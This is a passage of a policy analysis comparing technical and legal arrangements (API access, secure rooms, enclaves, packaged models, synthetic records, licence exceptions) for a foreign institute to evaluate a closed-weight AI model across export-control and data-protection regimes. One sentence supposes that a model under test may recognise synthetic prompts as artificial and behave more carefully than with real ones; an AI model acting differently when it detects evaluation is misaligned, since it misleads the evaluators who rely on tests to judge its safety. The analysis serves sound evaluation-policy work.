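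But the signature is only as trustworthy as the hardware. Someone with a stolen key like those in TEE.fail could register a good result for a model that nobody had tested, and users in other countries would have no easy way to notice. The two methods could be combined so that the enclave hides the questions and a zero-knowledge proof for a small random sample of answers makes forging a result much riskier, though the developer would have to see the questions in that sample. Each registry entry could also name the type of processor and the site, so that users would know which results to doubt when researchers next compromise a chip.

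## One evaluation under five technical arrangements

An institute in country B wants to test a closed-weight model that runs in country A. It has 5,000 secret prompts, 300 of them built from patient records that cannot legally leave country B. Country A requires a licence to export the weights but lets foreigners query the model. Nobody can lawfully put the weights and all 5,000 prompts on one machine unless one of the governments permits it or accepts that encryption makes permission unnecessary.

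The United States has become less like A. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and removed the control-list entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American developer now needs a licence to export its weights only if some other control applies, such as an is-informed letter like the one Anthropic received in June. China has moved closer to A. In October its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Their announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), already requires companies to register before they license any of these technologies for use abroad.

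### Querying the model over an API

In the simplest arrangement, the institute sends prompts to the developer's servers and reads the answers in B. It can send 4,700 of the prompts this way but has to omit the other 300, because they would leave B in readable form.

A's export control does not stop the test, because the weights do not move. China's proposal makes the same distinction. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson said that offering a restricted model through an API or an app is not a technology export, but deploying it locally abroad is. In June, the US government took the opposite view of such access.

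The institute has to trust the developer not to keep the prompts and to answer with the same model it sells. The institute can't study activations or retrain the model unless the developer builds those functions into the API.

### Visiting a secure room

The institute could instead send four testers to a locked room at the developer's offices, with the prompts on an encrypted drive. The 300 still could not leave the country, since B's law applies to records carried abroad by hand as well as those sent over a network. But a visit would give the testers deeper access, allowing them to read activations or inspect the code that runs the model without anyone sending the weights abroad.

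Whether visiting testers need a licence depends on what they see. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) applies the US deemed-export rule to foreigners touring factories. Under a similar rule, testers who only typed prompts and read answers would probably need no licence, but testers who studied the source code would need one even if they took no notes. Activations are harder to classify, because a tester with enough of them might reconstruct parts of the weights.

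If the four visitors split the 4,700 answers and spent two minutes on each, they would each need about 39 hours, which would use up a five-day testing period before they had followed up on anything odd. They would also be working on the developer's machines, so the developer could record every prompt unless it agreed not to.

Britain has had a similar arrangement since 2010, when Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, began paying for a centre in Banbury where security-cleared staff examined its source code for use in British networks. As late as 2019 the staff had trouble confirming that the code they examined was the code running in those networks. Evaluators visiting an AI developer would have the same trouble confirming that the model they tested was the one in use.

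### Whether encrypted weights are an export

The other arrangements rely on encryption. Technical proposals usually explain who can read the encrypted material, but say little about whether sending it counts as an export.

US export law deals with this directly. Under BIS's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, sending, taking or storing technology or software is not an export if it meets four conditions:

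- it is unclassified;
- end-to-end encryption protects it;
- the encryption meets the federal standard FIPS 140-2 or its successors, or is at least as effective;
- nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

"End-to-end" means the material stays encrypted from the sender's security boundary to the recipient's, and nobody gives a third party the means to decrypt it. The sender and the recipient may be the same person.

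An American company can therefore send encrypted technology to one of its American employees in Britain without a licence. BIS gives this example and adds that if a British colleague gets the same access, the company needs the same authorization as for an export to Britain. The exclusion depends on who can read the material as well as on the encryption.

Nobody reads the weights in an enclave in London, but the chip has to decrypt them to run the model. The developer could argue that the enclave is part of its own security boundary, which makes the developer both sender and recipient, and that no foreign person sees the weights. The preamble to the 2016 rule supports this argument because it says that theoretical or potential access is not a release (Federal Register, 2016). The example of the employee in Britain, who presumably decrypts the files there, also supports it.

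A regulator could answer that the exclusion covers only sending, taking and storing, and that running a model is none of these. The regulator could also point out that a cloud company owns the chip that holds the key, so the developer has arguably given a third party the means of decryption. Attacks such as TEE.fail strengthen that objection.

The developer probably has the better argument if it controls the release of the keys, the hardware is sound and the enclave is in a friendly country. But BIS had email and cloud storage in mind, and its 2016 answers do not mention enclaves. A careful developer would ask for a written opinion before sending anything. The argument fails if the enclave is in Beijing, because the developer would be intentionally storing the weights in an embargoed country.

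Encryption doesn't help with the model's answers, because staff in B have to read them. If an answer contains controlled technology, the developer needs the same authorization it would need to send the answer unencrypted.

### Whether encrypted records have left the country

European law has no similar exclusion. A hospital that encrypts patients' records and sends them to a company outside the European Economic Area is still transferring personal data, at least if the hospital keeps the key. But encryption can make the transfer lawful. The EDPB (2021), the board of European data protection regulators, lists it among the "supplementary measures" that a sender may need when standard contractual clauses alone would not protect the data from a foreign government.

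Storage is the easier case. The 2020 draft of these recommendations accepted encrypted backups abroad on several conditions. One condition, quoted in *Feedback to the European Data Protection Board in relation to Recommendations 01/2020* (2020), was that the keys stay solely with the sender, or with a trusted body in Europe or in a country whose data protection the EU considers adequate.

Processing is harder because a computer normally has to decrypt data to use it. The legal publisher JD Supra reported that the draft offered no measure that would permit a transfer to a cloud company that needs readable data. The final version kept this position for countries whose authorities have excessive powers to demand data, but it allowed that new technology might do the same work without readable data.

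An enclave might be that technology, since the cloud company never holds the key. A regulator who accepted this could treat the enclave much like an encrypted backup, but one who had followed the hardware attacks might refuse. Either way, the hospital would be making a transfer, so it would need standard clauses or another legal route.

China's Personal Information Protection Law probably leads to the same result. It lists encryption among the security measures that companies should take, and exempts only anonymised information. A record that someone can still decrypt is not anonymised, so a Chinese hospital should assume that sending it to a foreign enclave is an export. China appears to have published no rule on enclaves.

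B's law is stricter than either of these because it bars the records from leaving B at all. The ban would also apply to encrypted records unless B's government decided otherwise.

### Where to put the enclave

If the enclave is in A, the weights stay in A and the 4,700 prompts arrive encrypted, so the developer can't read them. This is an improvement on the API, but the 300 still can't be sent. The institute also has to trust a machine whose operator, and perhaps chip maker, answers to A's government.

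According to BIS, foreign technology stored on an American server is subject to US export rules while it is there, even if it's encrypted. A prompt containing controlled attack code might therefore need a licence to be sent back to the institute. The institute can avoid this by keeping its own copy and having the enclave delete its copy.

An enclave in B could run all 5,000 prompts, because the patient records would never leave the country. The encrypted weights would cross the border, so A would have to accept the argument about encryption or grant a licence. The developer would also have to trust B's government not to tamper with the hardware.

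A third country is the worst place to run this test, because the weights would have to leave A and the 300 prompts would have to leave B. It makes sense only if the institute drops those prompts and the two governments distrust each other too much to run the test in either A or B.

Shipping the chips there may also require a licence. The US rule of November 2026 requires one to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, but generally exempts companies headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company's data centre in Singapore would therefore be easier to equip than one belonging to Singapore's government.

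Another part of that rule matters if B is China. The exporter of the chips needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An NVIDIA H100 counts for nearly 16,000 units, so the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s. A test on 25 H100s would be far below the limit. However, the limit applies to the total that a data centre provides to all such companies, so a busy data centre could already be above it.

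Wherever the enclave is, it can't safely host agents that need the open internet. No one has yet shown that it works for a model too large for one GPU.

### Sending a packaged model to B

The developer could also put the model in a container and send it to the institute, much as researchers send tumour models to hospitals through MedPerf. The institute could then run all 5,000 prompts on its own computers and repeat the test whenever it liked. If the developer agreed, the institute could also read activations or retrain the model.

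If the institute can open the package, sending it is an ordinary export of weights and needs A's licence. If the package opens only inside an enclave, the legal position is the same as for any other enclave in B. The developer has to trust the institute to protect the weights and delete them afterwards, and the institute has to trust that the package contains the real model.

Like any downloaded model, the package would usually lack the online service's filters and search tools. A smaller version might not need the licence. China's proposal, for example, does not treat lightweight versions that run on a user's own device as technology exports. But the institute would then be testing a different model, which might lack the full model's dangerous abilities.

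| Arrangement | What crosses the border | Main legal obstacle | Who has to trust whom | Prompts it can run | What it can't test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access from B | Readable prompts and answers | B's data law | The institute trusts the developer | 4,700 | Activations and retraining, unless the API offers them |
| Secure room in A | Staff, prompts and notes | B's data law; A's deemed-export rule for deeper access | The institute trusts the developer's machines | 4,700 | Anything that takes longer than the visit |
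| Enclave in A | Encrypted prompts and answers | B's data law | The institute trusts A's operator and the chip maker | 4,700 | Agents on the open internet; for now, the largest models |
| Enclave in B | Encrypted weights | A's export control, unless encryption takes the weights outside it | The developer trusts B's operator and the chip maker | 5,000 | As for an enclave in A |
| Enclave in a third country | Encrypted weights and prompts | Both | Both trust the host country and the chip maker | 4,700 | As for an enclave in A |
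| Packaged model in B | Weights | A's export control | The developer trusts the institute | 5,000 | The online service's filters and tools |

### Keeping only the 300 prompts in B

The institute could send 4,700 prompts to A and keep the other 300 in B. Those 300 would still need a model in B to answer them, so either the developer sends its weights there for 6% of the prompts or the institute goes without those results.

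Leaving out the patient prompts could make the results misleading. Suppose the model gives unsafe answers to 5% of the ordinary prompts and 20% of the patient ones. The full test would produce 295 unsafe answers, a rate of 5.9%. The reduced test would show a rate of 5%, with no sign that the model is four times as likely to give an unsafe answer to a patient prompt. Real medical notes contain abbreviations, contradictions and missing facts, which is presumably why the institute wanted to use them.

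If the developer agrees to a short run in B, the 300 prompts are enough to detect this problem. A failure rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so it would be clearly distinguishable from 5%. The sample would be too small to show which kinds of patient the model handles worst.

The two halves of the test might not be comparable, however, if their settings differed, as they did in the AI institutes' first joint exercise. The institute could check for this by running 200 of the ordinary prompts in both places with randomness switched off. If the two set-ups gave different answers to 2% of all prompts, the check would have a 98% chance of finding at least one mismatch. Different hardware can cause a few harmless mismatches, so someone would have to look at each one.

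### Replacing the patients with synthetic ones

With synthetic records, all 5,000 prompts could go to A. Doctors can invent the cases, which then contain nobody's data, or software can learn the patterns in real records and generate new ones. Generated records sometimes contain personal data, because the software may memorise an unusual patient's details and reproduce them. Before letting the records leave, B's regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that this has not happened.

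Synthetic patients are likely to be easier than real ones, which would make the model look safer than it is. Generators tend to reproduce common patterns better than rare ones. If one real record in 100 involved a dangerous combination of drugs, 300 real records would have a 95% chance of including at least one, but 300 generated records might include none. Notes written by a language model are also tidier than a doctor's, and the model under test may recognise them as artificial and behave more carefully than it would with real notes.

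The institute can estimate the size of the problem without sending anything abroad. It could run both sets on an open-weight model in B and compare the results. Suppose that model fails on 54 of the 300 real prompts (18%) and 33 of the 300 synthetic ones (11%). Its odds of failure are then about 1.8 times as high on real records:

(54 / 246) ÷ (33 / 267) ≈ 1.8.

If the closed model in A fails on 6% of the synthetic prompts, the same ratio suggests a failure rate of about 10% on real ones. Chance variation in the comparison alone puts that rate anywhere from 7% to 15%. The calculation also assumes that real records are harder for both models by the same factor, but a stronger model might cope well with messy notes. The institute should therefore report the 6% and the adjusted range together, and say which prompts were synthetic.

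With so few records, it might be better to ask the patients for consent to export their data. Some data laws allow this, though B's may not. At half an hour each, 300 conversations would take 150 hours. Patients who agree may differ from those who refuse, but 200 real records would probably still be more informative than 300 synthetic ones.

### Permission for evaluators

The least risky legal change would be for B to let its institute send the 300 prompts, encrypted, to an approved enclave in A. All 5,000 prompts could then run without moving the weights. B could require the enclave to delete the prompts after the test and to return patient details only to the institute. A leak would still be serious for up to 300 people, and some of them might object. But a stolen copy of a frontier model could harm far more people, and nobody could recall it.

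A could instead create a licence exception, a standing rule that allows certain exports without an individual licence. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 740—License Exceptions* (2019) lists a US exception for governments and international organizations that also covers international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A similar exception for AI evaluators could name the eligible institutes, require them to keep weights in approved hardware, and set a date for deletion.

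To be useful, the exception would have to cover access to the running model as well as the weights, and apply to the institutes' foreign staff. It would also have to remain valid when the Commerce Department sends a developer an is-informed letter. Otherwise an order like the one in June would cancel the exception when a model was most worth testing.

No government appears to have proposed an exception specifically for AI evaluators. The AI Diffusion Rule contained exceptions that would have helped institutes in allied countries, but the November rule removed several of them along with the entry for weights. The US government's newer framework for AI models may impose its own restrictions. It was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unanswered whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Publishing that part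 of the framework would help foreign institutes even if it did restrict sharing.

China's proposal comes closer to an exception. Under the ministry's plan, as quoted by CCTV News, some activities would receive a licence automatically, almost as soon as a company files. These are open-source releases, joint research using foreign resources, work on international standards and relatively low-risk deployments, such as those on a company's own cloud abroad. A joint safety evaluation might qualify as research, and an enclave in the developer's own foreign data centre might qualify as its own cloud.

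Cyber evaluators would probably benefit least, because the same proposal would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. Public comments closed on 15 November. In the meantime, registration does not seem to be a major obstacle, at least for well-known companies. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television announced on 22 October that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered.

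Regulators could remove some uncertainty without any new law. BIS could state in its published guidance whether decryption inside an enclave counts as an export and what hardware is good enough. European regulators could do the same for personal data. The chip rule offers an earlier opportunity, because BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) invites comments for 60 days after publication. An institute in Singapore, for example, could use that time to request an exemption for chips it needs only for evaluations.
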